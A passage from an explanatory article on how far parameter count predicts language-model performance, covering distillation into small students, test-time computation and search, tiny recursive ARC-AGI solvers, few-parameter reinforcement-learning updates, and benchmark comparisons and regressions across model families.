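Long solutions helped only the students with at least 7 billion parameters, and four Llama students showed the same pattern. The exact size at which long solutions start to help is uncertain, because many of the differences are small and some benchmarks have only a few dozen problems.

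Small models below the crossover can still benefit from long solutions. Training the 3B student on a mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short ones raised its average to 45.9%, higher than training on either kind alone. Long solutions were also much less of a disadvantage for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics, which led Li and colleagues to suspect that small students often lack the background knowledge to follow the reasoning. The success of DeepSeek's 1.5B student fits this explanation, since it also had a background in mathematics. It was also trained on about a hundred times as many examples.

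Other results also suggest that the training method is partly responsible. In *SOD* (2026), a 0.6B student did worse with a 14B teacher than with a 4B one under plain on-policy distillation, but weighting the steps of each attempt differently made the 14B teacher the better one. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) finds that the benefits of a stronger teacher can outweigh the capacity gap, largely because a stronger teacher supplies more usable training data. The paper recommends first checking that distillation helps at all, then choosing the better-performing teacher if the difference is substantial.

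The small students in *Solving Without Stopping* had trouble ending their reasoning. When the 0.6B student was trained with a reasoning phase, the share of its responses that finished reasoning fell from 58% to 11% within the first ten steps. The teacher scores only the tokens that the student writes. Training reinforced stopping after a correct solution, but few of this student's stops had followed one. In responses that ran on, the teacher almost never gave stopping a noticeable probability, so nothing encouraged the student to stop. The student often wrote the right number early in an unfinished response and then kept going, so its low score understates how much mathematics a 0.6B model can hold.

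### Were the teacher's extra parameters unnecessary?

If a student matches its teacher on a test, a model of the student's size is large enough to do that well on the test, once somebody has found the right parameters. The larger model may still have been necessary to find them, and it may also have abilities that the test doesn't measure.

DeepSeek's 1.5B student is much less capable outside mathematics than its mathematics scores suggest. It gets 86% of R1's score on MATH-500 but only about a quarter of R1's score in programming. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, it scores 9 points above guessing, while R1 scores 46 points above. It beats a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the AIME mathematics problems, 28.9% to 16.0%, but loses to it on GPQA Diamond, 33.8% to 65.0%.

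Small students can also be unreliable on easy problems. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) tests models on variations of a simple puzzle: if Alice has a certain number of brothers and sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? The smaller distilled models averaged less than 20% correct, while most distilled models with 32 or 70 billion parameters averaged between 40% and 60%, as good as R1 or better. DeepSeek's 32B student was an exception, although it had the highest AIME score of the company's six students. A model that does well on hard competition problems can therefore still do badly on simple ones, and size alone can't explain this student's weakness.

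The clearest loss is in factual knowledge. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) tested R1 and smaller versions on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, and made the models answer from memory. Scores fell sharply from R1 to the smaller models. The 32B student reasoned slightly better than the 70B one but did far worse on MuSiQue. *Reasoning-Aware Compression* (2026), which also treats MuSiQue as a test of knowledge, reports scores of 7.9% for the 7B Qwen student and 14.3% for the 8B Llama one, although the Qwen student does better on AIME.

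Lack of room is only one possible reason. In the biography experiments, models needed hundreds of exposures to a fact to store it efficiently, and 800,000 examples, mostly of reasoning, can't repeat many facts that often. The students probably got most of their facts from their original training, which would explain why two models of similar size with the same teacher differ so much. These scores therefore don't measure how much of R1's knowledge a 7B model could hold. But if R1 stores more facts than fit into 7 billion parameters, no method of distillation can transfer them all.

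For some uses, retrieved text can supply the facts a small model lacks. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* found that the 7B student scored higher on MuSiQue with retrieved passages than the 32B student did from memory. The paper concludes that the smaller model had lost much of the knowledge but had not clearly lost the ability to combine facts. However, the 32B student didn't receive the same passages, and it might have made better use of them.

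## Can more computation make up for fewer parameters?

In theory, a short program can replace a long one if it has enough time. In practice, a language model can use extra time by processing more tokens before it answers. A 1B model that writes 14,000 tokens performs about as many operations as a 14B model that writes 1,000. Whether it answers as well depends on the kind of problem.

### Reasoning, sampling and search

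Test-time computation is the computation a model performs to answer a question. One way to increase it is to have the model reason for longer, writing out intermediate steps and reading them back as input. The text stores partial results, so a model with 30 layers can carry out a calculation with hundreds of successive steps. Not all of this text is useful. ARC Prize (2025), the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 reasoning tokens for one visual puzzle, while the Deep Think version of Gemini 3 used 138,000.

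Another way is repeated sampling, in which the model attempts the problem several times from the start. The attempts differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, makes ten independent attempts, and a perfect checker recognises any correct solution. The model fails only if all ten attempts fail, so its chance of success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893,

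or about 89%. If the software stops at the first correct solution, it needs 4.5 attempts on average. Ten attempts by a 1B model take about as much computation as one attempt of the same length by a 10B model, so sampling is the better choice here unless the 10B model solves the problem more than 89% of the time.

The gain shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions. If the model solves the problem in only 0.1% of attempts, ten attempts give it about a 1% chance of success, and it needs about 2,300 to reach 90%. An imperfect checker also limits the gain. If it accepts every correct solution but also 10% of wrong ones, the first accepted solution is right only 71% of the time, however many attempts the model makes.

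A model that scores 20% on a test does not necessarily have a 20% chance of solving each problem. If it always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the others, ten attempts are no better than one. Real tests fall between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the faults in a set of real software projects with one attempt and 56% with 250. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault on every attempt, ten attempts would have fixed 82% of them. Its chance of fixing many of the faults must therefore have been much lower than 15.9%.

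Search uses a checker before the solution is complete. The model proposes several versions of the next step, the checker scores them, and the model continues from the best. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model gets each right half the time. On average, one complete attempt in 32 is correct, so repeated sampling takes an average of 160 steps. With a perfect checker for individual steps, search takes an average of two tries per step, or ten in total. In practice, the checker is usually another neural network trained to estimate whether a step is correct, and it makes mistakes.

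### Against a model 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared extra test-time computation with extra parameters on competition mathematics in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*. They trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 either to revise its own answers or to search with a checker. They compared it with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and gave one answer per question without extra computation.

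To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total computation for training and use. Suppose both train on D tokens, and the larger one, with M times the parameters, then writes U tokens for users. The smaller model is cheaper to train and to run, and its developer can spend the savings on its answers. The computation per answer can then grow by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1) × D/U.

With M = 14, the smaller model can use about 258 times its usual computation per answer if U is 16% of D, but only 16 times if U is 22 times D. As U grows further, the factor approaches 14, because the computation saved on training is spread over more answers.

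Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the smaller model solved them in 2,048 attempts. The smaller model usually did better on easy and medium questions, and with light use it sometimes did better on harder ones too. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, where extra attempts and revisions barely helped. It also did better under heavy use, except on easy questions.

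The comparison somewhat favours the smaller model, because its budget excluded the computation used to grade the questions by difficulty. The larger model also trained on no more text than the smaller one, which the team notes isn't the most efficient way to use extra training computation. The team chose mathematics because they expected extra computation during answering to help most when a model already has the necessary knowledge.

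Later results with small models look stronger. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1B model with a well-chosen search method beat a 405B model on MATH-500, and that a 7B model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and AIME 2024. These sizes exclude the network that checks the models' solutions. The best search method depended strongly on which solver and checker were used and on the difficulty of the problem.

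When models of every size reason at length, the larger ones still tend to do better. *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) cites evidence of this from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. It also finds that a classifier could tell the reasoning of Qwen3 0.6B from that of Qwen3 32B with 80% to 93% accuracy, even though the larger model had been the smaller one's teacher. Extra computation can help a small model outperform a larger one that answers immediately, but the larger model can usually improve in the same way.

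### A network with 7 million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) carries the exchange much further. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained this network of about 7 million parameters to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. TRM isn't a language model. It predicts the whole answer grid at once, then improves it:

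1. Convert the input grid into vectors, x, and start with a provisional answer, y, and a set of working notes, z, which are also vectors.
2. Update z six times, using x, y and the current z each time.
3. Update y once, using y and z.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 three times in total, which completes one round of improvement.
5. Repeat for up to 16 rounds, then convert y into a grid.

During training, the software compares the answer with the correct grid after every round and adjusts the parameters. A single two-layer network performs all the updates. It runs 21 times per round, or 336 times in 16 rounds, so the input passes through the equivalent of 672 layers. TRM also solves 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, for instance with the colours swapped or the grid rotated, and submits the most common answers. Although TRM takes up little storage, the rule of 2N gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations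 in all for a 30 × 30 grid, as many as an 8B model performs to write 260,000 tokens.

The table compares its scores on the public evaluation puzzles with those of other models, using the parameter counts that Jolicoeur-Martineau lists.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI o3-mini (high) | Unknown | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | 37.0% | 4.9% |
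| Grok 4 (thinking) | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Small network, direct prediction | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |

More parameters made TRM worse at Sudoku. When trained on only 1,000 puzzles and run at a similar total depth, a four-layer version solved 79.5% of new puzzles and the two-layer version solved 87.4%. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting. Even the two-layer version, which has 5 million parameters for this task, is a much longer description than Sudoku requires, since a program of a few dozen lines can solve every puzzle by trial and error.

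#### Training on the test puzzles

The comparison with language models is uneven because TRM trains on the example pairs of the puzzles in the test. This isn't cheating, since it doesn't see the answers to the test grids, but it can't attempt a new puzzle without more training. Every version of every puzzle has its own trained vector of 512 numbers, which acts as a label for the rule. With 960 puzzles in about 1,000 versions each, these vectors contain up to 490 million numbers, about 70 times as many as the network itself has. The usual figure of 7 million parameters excludes them, although TRM uses only one vector at a time.

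When Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, replaced the labels with a blank or random one, TRM's accuracy fell from 40% to zero. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, tried adapting a trained TRM to new puzzles by training only new labels, and the model scored close to zero. Retraining the whole network worked better, with a score of 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles within a competition's computing limits. The trained network evidently isn't a general puzzle solver that needs only a short description of each new rule.

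HRM, TRM's predecessor, also gained most of its ability from training on the test puzzles' examples. In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM scored 41% after training on 960 puzzles and still scored 31% after training only on examples from the 400 test puzzles. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained the same way, scored within about 5 points of HRM.

#### Where the computation helps

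Recursion adds less accuracy at answer time than TRM's design suggests. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that accuracy was already 38.25% after the first recursion step and rose only to about 40% with the full number of steps. Voting mattered more, since a single attempt without altered versions of the puzzle scored only 29.25%. ARC Prize's experiments with HRM suggest that repeated rounds help mainly during training. Training with up to 16 rounds instead of one raised the accuracy of the model's first prediction by more than 15 percentage points.

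One possible reason more passes stop helping is that the network gets stuck. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) finds that HRM tends to settle into the first stable state it reaches, where further updates no longer change it. Some of these states correspond to wrong answers, which more computation can't correct unless something pushes the network out of that state.

The benefit of recursion also varies with the task. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compares a 13.6-million-parameter recursive network with a non-recursive network and with Qwen3.6 27B. The recursive network builds on HRM and TRM but adds a new mechanism that limits how much each update can change the working notes. The researchers trained the two small networks, but not Qwen, for each task.

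| Task | Recursive network | Network without recursion | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 98.4% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path through a maze | 84.7% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, two attempts | 59.5% | 33.5% | 36.25% |
| ARC-AGI-2, two attempts | 11.7% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The gap between the two small networks is largest on Sudoku and mazes, where one part of the answer constrains many others. The training method can matter as much as the amount of computation. One experiment changed only which of the network's repeated passes were used to adjust its parameters during training. Accuracy on unfamiliar arithmetic problems was 18% with one setting and 71% with another, although the network performed the same number of operations to answer.

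An even smaller system, CompressARC, has 76,000 parameters and no earlier training. For each puzzle, it starts from random parameter values and searches for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card for values that give the puzzle the shortest description, measured in bits. A shorter description is more likely to capture the puzzle's rule than to list every coloured square. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

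### Thirteen trained numbers

TRM had to learn its task from scratch. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, studied how little of an existing language model has to change for it to improve at mathematics. They left all 7.6 billion parameters of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B Instruct as they were and added a small correction to each large matrix W:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

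U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which it transforms its input most strongly. The main experiments use the two strongest directions, so each P is a 2 × 2 grid of random numbers, fixed before training, that mixes them. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, and many matrices share them. Thirteen trained numbers can thus shift billions of parameters, but only along a few directions set in advance.

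The model was trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It attempted each problem four times and got a reward when the final answer was right. Its score rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. At 16 bits each, 13 parameters take up 26 bytes.

As a control, the team trained the same few numbers on written solutions. The score reached only 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains too much irrelevant information. Training a model to imitate it gives the wording as much weight as the mathematics, and 26 bytes can't hold both. A reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit, but that bit is relevant. The explanation is plausible, though the two methods also differ in whose text the model learns from, since reinforcement learning uses the model's own.

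The 15-point gain is less certain than the final score. Another table in the paper shows a gain of less than 4 points on GSM8K, from 88.2% before training to 91.8% after training 13 numbers on harder problems. The 88.2% figure comes from earlier work. The harder tests provide better evidence. Training all 7.6 billion parameters raised the average across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 55.2%. Training 13 numbers raised it to 50.1%, about two thirds of the full gain, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%.

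#### Was the skill already there?

The obvious objection is that the model already knew how to solve these problems. Morris and colleagues consider this a likely explanation themselves. They suggest that the training may mainly change the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions. Several of their results support this:

- Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get 95% of the benefit of full training, and very small updates improved only the larger models.
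- Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Meta's Llama models for the same performance. With fewer than five, Llama barely improved. The team notes that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its original training.

The experiment therefore shows that a 26-byte update can select a behaviour from a model that already has most of what the behaviour requires, not that 13 parameters can do mathematics. A prompt can do the same, and "Think step by step, please" is also 26 bytes long. The update can't have stored the answers to the 7,500 training problems, because 208 bits are far too few.

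In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

K(improved model) ≤ K(original model) + 208 bits + c,

where c covers the fixed instructions for applying the update. This is a measured example of capability rising while description length stays almost the same. But the improved model still needs the original's 15 gigabytes, so the result says nothing about how small a model with this skill could be.

The number of bits required for a given gain in capability therefore depends on what the model already contains and how easily training can reach it. Arbitrary facts are the exception, because the number of bits needed to store them doesn't fall in this way. The 208 bits that raised the mathematics score could store at most 23 founding years at 9 bits each.

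### What extra computation can't replace

Missing facts are the clearest limit on what more computation can do, as the most obscure questions in Li's test showed. A model that kept guessing a museum's founding year would eventually guess correctly, but a checker could recognise the right year only if it contained that fact. ARC Prize concludes from the 2025 results that current systems can reliably automate a task only if the underlying model knows enough about the subject and there is a way to verify success.

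Many tasks have no such test. Software can run a program or check a formal proof, but it can't check whether legal advice is good or an essay is persuasive. Voting can replace a checker when answers are short and the right one is the most common. But if a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

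Searching too hard with a trained checker can make results worse, because the search also finds wrong answers that the checker rates highly. Snell and colleagues had this problem with a checker trained on published judgements of GPT-4's solutions. Even choosing the highest-rated of several PaLM 2 answers exploited the checker's mistakes, so they trained a new one on PaLM 2's own attempts.

Extra computation can also be expensive. According to ARC Prize, a system by the company Poetiq that repeatedly generates and checks solutions raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. Models with few parameters aren't necessarily cheap to use either. In ARC Prize's replication, TRM scored 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.10 per puzzle. By the end of 2025, Anthropic's far larger Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20. Anthropic had already paid to train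 its model, while anyone who uses TRM on new puzzles has to train it on them first.

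## How well does parameter count predict scores across today's models?

Parameter count predicts the order of scores almost perfectly within some families of language models from a single developer. It is a much weaker predictor when comparing models from different developers, and a smaller model can outscore a larger one that is a year older.

### Models from one family

Google's open Gemma 4 models come in five sizes. The table shows their scores on tests of broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), competition mathematics (AIME 2026) and programming (LiveCodeBench v6). The scores come from *Gemma 4 31B*, the description Google DeepMind published with the largest model.

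| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 5.1 billion | 2.3 billion | 60.0% | 37.5% | 44.0% |
| E4B | 8 billion | 4.5 billion | 69.4% | 42.5% | 52.0% |
| 12B | 12 billion | 12 billion | 77.2% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| 26B A4B | 25.2 billion | 3.8 billion | 82.6% | 88.3% | 77.1% |
| 31B | 30.7 billion | 30.7 billion | 85.2% | 89.2% | 80.0% |

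The order of the models by total parameters matches their order by score in every column, and on 12 of the 13 tests for which all five models have scores. The exception is Tau2, a test of using software tools, where the 12B model beats the 26B model by less than a point. Active parameter count predicts scores less well. The 26B model is a mixture of experts and uses fewer parameters per token than E4B, but it beats E4B on all 13 tests.

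Size predicts the models' ranking much better than the gaps between their scores. Going from 8 to 12 billion total parameters adds 35 points in mathematics, while going from 12 to 25 billion adds 11. One reason may be that the 12B model uses 2.7 times as many parameters per token as the 8B model, E4B, whose large lookup tables count towards its total but account for little of its computation. The 12B model also processes images differently from the others.

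The gaps between the models' scores also depend on the test. In *Gemma 4* (2026), the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reports its own measurements for four of the sizes, which rank in the same order, with scores of 15, 19, 31 and 39 on its Intelligence Index. The 31B model leads the 26B model by 8 points on this index, but by less than 3 points on each test in the table, where both models score closer to the maximum.

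An older study found similar regularity in many families. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They looked for the weighted average of the eight scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. This one number, S, captured nearly 80% of the variation. Within a family f, it followed a straight line,

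S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f,

where C is the computation used for training, and θ_f and ν_f are constants for that family. The line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family that had a consistent recipe and comparable figures for computation. If a developer trains every size on the same number of tokens, C is proportional to the parameter count, so size would predict S equally well.

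The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because most families have only three to five sizes, and a line with two adjustable constants will pass close to three points that rise steadily. The constants also differ between families, so we can't use the line for Google's models to predict the scores of Alibaba's. Ruan and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how efficiently developers turn computation into ability.

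### Different developers in the same year

The next table lists 12 open models, each from a different developer, with their November 2026 scores on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index. The scores and sizes come from *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, Artificial Analysis' Japanese-language comparison of open models. Two of the sizes have some support from the developers. Qwen puts 27B in its model's name, and Willison quotes Moonshot AI as giving 2.8 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, an earlier version of K3.1 Pro.

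| Model | Index score | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| Tencent Hy4 | 35 | 774 billion | 50 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | 552 billion | 16 billion |
| GLM-5.3 | 32 | 753 billion | 40 billion |
| Inkling 2 Small | 31 | 594 billion | 17 billion |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 | 1 trillion | 42 billion |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | 30 | 560 billion | 25 billion |
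| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | 27 billion | 27 billion |
| K2 Horizon | 18 | 375 billion | 23 billion |
| Beam 1.0 | 18 | 501 billion | 23 billion |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 | 120 billion | 12 billion |

The index combines nine tests. Version 5.0 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category that includes factual recall (Raschka, 2026).

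A rank correlation measures how well the order by size matches the order by score. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For total parameters, Σd² is 92 and n is 12, so ρ is 0.68. For active parameters, ρ is 0.47.

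In the table, 64 pairs of models have different scores. The model with more total parameters scores higher in 48 of them (75%), and the model with more active parameters scores higher in 44 (69%), compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the correlation with total parameters would run from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the table is too little evidence that total parameters predict scores better than active ones. Without the largest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the correlations with total and active parameters fall to 0.58 and 0.31. Among the nine models with more than 500 billion total parameters, the correlation with the total is only 0.33. Size is most informative when models differ greatly in size, so a buyer comparing two leading models of 600 billion and a trillion parameters learns very little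 from it.

The sample isn't random either. Alibaba appears with a 27-billion-parameter model, although it has also released one with 2.4 trillion. The table omits the many small models that score close to zero, which would strengthen the correlation if included, and large models that turned out badly, which would weaken it.

#### Equal sizes, unequal scores

Even when two Alibaba models share a version number, the larger one isn't necessarily better. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* uses another measure, the Progress Index, a statistical estimate of general ability based on the company's tests. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scores 320 with 180 billion total parameters and 6 billion active ones. Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B scores 318 with 13 times as many total parameters and 16 times as many active ones. The much larger model has no visible advantage, though the two-point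 gap is too small to show that the smaller one is better, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gains five points just from a higher reasoning effort setting.

Models of almost equal size can have quite different scores. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters and scores 240, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has 120 billion and scores 284. Mistral Medium 3.5, which appears to be dense, has 128 billion parameters and scores 257. Ling-3.0-flash-VL scores 281 with a similar total but only 5.5 billion active parameters. Some of these gaps reflect the models' ages, because the list mixes several generations.

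Comparing models by size is also harder because some reason for longer than others. In April 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 39, but Artificial Analysis found that the Qwen model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens. The smaller model therefore used about twice as much computation on the tokens it wrote. Raschka warns that index scores alone can't show why one model beats another, since architecture, training data, later training, tools and reasoning settings all affect the result.

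Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that the best open model scored 54. The best in November scored 46 because the newer version has different tests.

### Newer models against older ones

Gemma 4 E2B is the smallest model in its family, and Gemma 3 27B was the largest of the previous generation. E2B has less than a fifth as many parameters as the 27B model, or about a twelfth if we exclude E2B's lookup tables. It still scores higher on 9 of the 12 tests for which Google DeepMind gives both scores. The table shows eight of the 12 tests, including the three on which E2B scores lower.

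| Test | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 37.5% | 20.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 44.0% | 29.1% |
| MATH-Vision (mathematics with images) | 52.4% | 46.0% |
| BigBench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 21.9% | 19.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 43.4% | 42.4% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| MMMLU (broad knowledge in many languages) | 67.4% | 70.7% |
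| MMMU Pro (questions on many subjects with images) | 44.2% | 49.7% |

The three tests on which the small model scores lower are all exams that cover many subjects. This fits the evidence that small models have improved much more at procedures than at storing facts, although such exams test more than recall. The small model's higher scores on other tests are partly due to extra computation. Gemma 4 has a mode in which it reasons before answering, while the scores for Gemma 3 are without reasoning. The comparison therefore shows which model does better in use, but not which would do better with the same computation per question.

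The next size up, Gemma 4 E4B, has 8 billion parameters in total and beats Gemma 3 27B on all 12 tests, though its lead on MMLU-Pro is less than two points.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) compares two of Alibaba's base models, which avoids the problem of reasoning modes. The company's earlier flagship has 397 billion total parameters, 17 billion of them active. The newer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion, 6 billion of them active, plus 51 billion in tables that hold a vector for each of many short sequences of tokens. The newer model scores higher on 8 of the 14 benchmarks and trails by at most 2.6 points on the other 6. It was trained on about a third as many tokens, with about a ninth of the computation. More training can't explain why the smaller model caught up, so the developers must have improved the architecture, the data or the training method.

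The extra tables are an example of why a model's size has become hard to state. They take up a lot of storage but add almost no computation, and they sit in ordinary memory instead of on the chip that runs the model. The model has 176 billion parameters with the tables and 125 billion without them, and Artificial Analysis lists 180 billion. The Qwen team found that enlarging the tables kept lowering the loss, but benchmark scores levelled off. Past that point, adding more of these parameters would not raise the model's scores.

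The same paper describes an experiment in which parameter count couldn't predict the differences in scores, because all three models had 25 billion total and 3 billion active parameters. They were also trained on the same 480 billion tokens. The first model used ordinary attention in every layer. In three layers out of four, the second used attention to only the last 128 tokens, and the third used a fixed-size memory that summarises the earlier text. Both methods need less computation than ordinary attention. The models averaged 49.9%, 51.2% and 53.8% respectively on nine benchmarks. In mathematics, the model with the fixed-size memory scored 54.0%, compared with 49.4% for ordinary attention and 45.5% for the 128-token window.

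### What regressions add

Comparing selected pairs of models can't show how much size matters on average. Two studies use regression, which fits a formula to data from many models at once, to separate the effects of size and training from other influences.

#### Size and tokens, plus design choices

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, recorded the design of 92 dense base models released between 2019 and 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They trained software to predict each model's benchmark scores and tested it on models not used to train it. One version used only the number of parameters and training tokens. Another could also use details of the architecture and the training data, such as the share of code. The table shows the average error in percentage points. The baseline predicts the median score for every model.

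| Benchmark | Baseline | Size and tokens | With design details |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, with five worked examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Knowing a model's size and number of training tokens removes about two thirds of the error in predicting its MMLU score, but less than a third on HumanEval, which tests programming. This makes sense because a large model trained on little code will program badly. Adding design details reduced the remaining error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%.

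The share of code in the training data was one of the most useful details. Models with more than about 20% to 25% code did better at programming but worse on tests of ordinary language, and 15% to 25% seemed a reasonable compromise. Liu and colleagues then trained several 460-million-parameter models on different mixtures, and the results mostly agreed with these findings.

The modest improvement from design details may understate how much design matters, because the software could use only what developers had published, and a label such as "web text" doesn't distinguish a carefully filtered collection from a poor one. The study also excluded mixture-of-experts models, and few of its models had more than 50 billion parameters.

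#### Computation against "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether some developers have methods that let them get more from the same computation. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted the formula

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder.

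Here y is the score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing, and C is training computation, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The period term captures progress shared by all developers, and the developer term captures the advantage of a particular company. The remainder is the part of an individual model's score that the other terms don't account for.

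The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, and the estimate of β is 0.79. Using ten times as much computation therefore multiplies the odds by e^0.79, or 2.2. A model that scores 40% would be expected to reach about 59%.

Across all 809 models, differences in training computation accounted for 32% of the variation and the remainder for 47%. Among 122 models from major developers, computation accounted for 45% and the remainder for 36%.

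Mertens and colleagues also convert the other terms into equivalent amounts of computation. Shared progress over the period had the same effect as 7.5 times as much computation. The least efficient group needed about 61 times as much computation as the most efficient developer to get the same result. Even with developer and period accounted for, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its computation 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. By the formula, two such models with the same training computation might score 70% and 40%.

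Interpreting these factors requires some caution. A developer that trains a small model on a larger model's outputs looks efficient, because C doesn't include the larger model's compute. Many of the 809 entries are also variants of the same base models. On the main leaderboard that the study used, 770 models derive from just 211 base models. Variants of one base model have the same size and nearly the same C, so almost any difference between their scores falls in the remainder.

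Computation appears to matter far more among the very best models, where the study attributes 80% to 90% of performance to it. The best score rose from 30.2% at the start of the period, by Llama 2 70B, to 84.6% at the end, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. The formula attributes 2.9 to extra computation, 0.7 to shared progress and 0.3 to the developer. It subtracts 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient relative to OpenAI's models than Llama 2 70B was relative to Meta's.

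The two sets of figures are compatible. Training computation grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and over that range it outweighs differences in technique. (The GPT-4.5 figures are outsiders' estimates, but computation was still the main factor when the team excluded all models with such estimates.) Technique matters more for small models. The computation major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific methods contributing about equally.

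The study leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 for lack of data on the computation they use to answer. It therefore describes a kind of model that developers have since moved away from.

### Why size gets too much credit

Both regressions use training tokens as well as parameters. Someone who knows only the parameter count has less information, and can easily attribute to the parameters the effects of other things that usually come with them.

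Training computation is the clearest example. Suppose the formula from Mertens and colleagues holds exactly. If a developer makes a model ten times larger and trains it on the same text, computation rises tenfold and the log-odds rise by 0.79. If the developer also uses ten times as much text, computation rises a hundredfold and the log-odds by 1.58. Anyone who compares only the sizes will attribute all 1.58 to the parameters, although half of it comes from the data.

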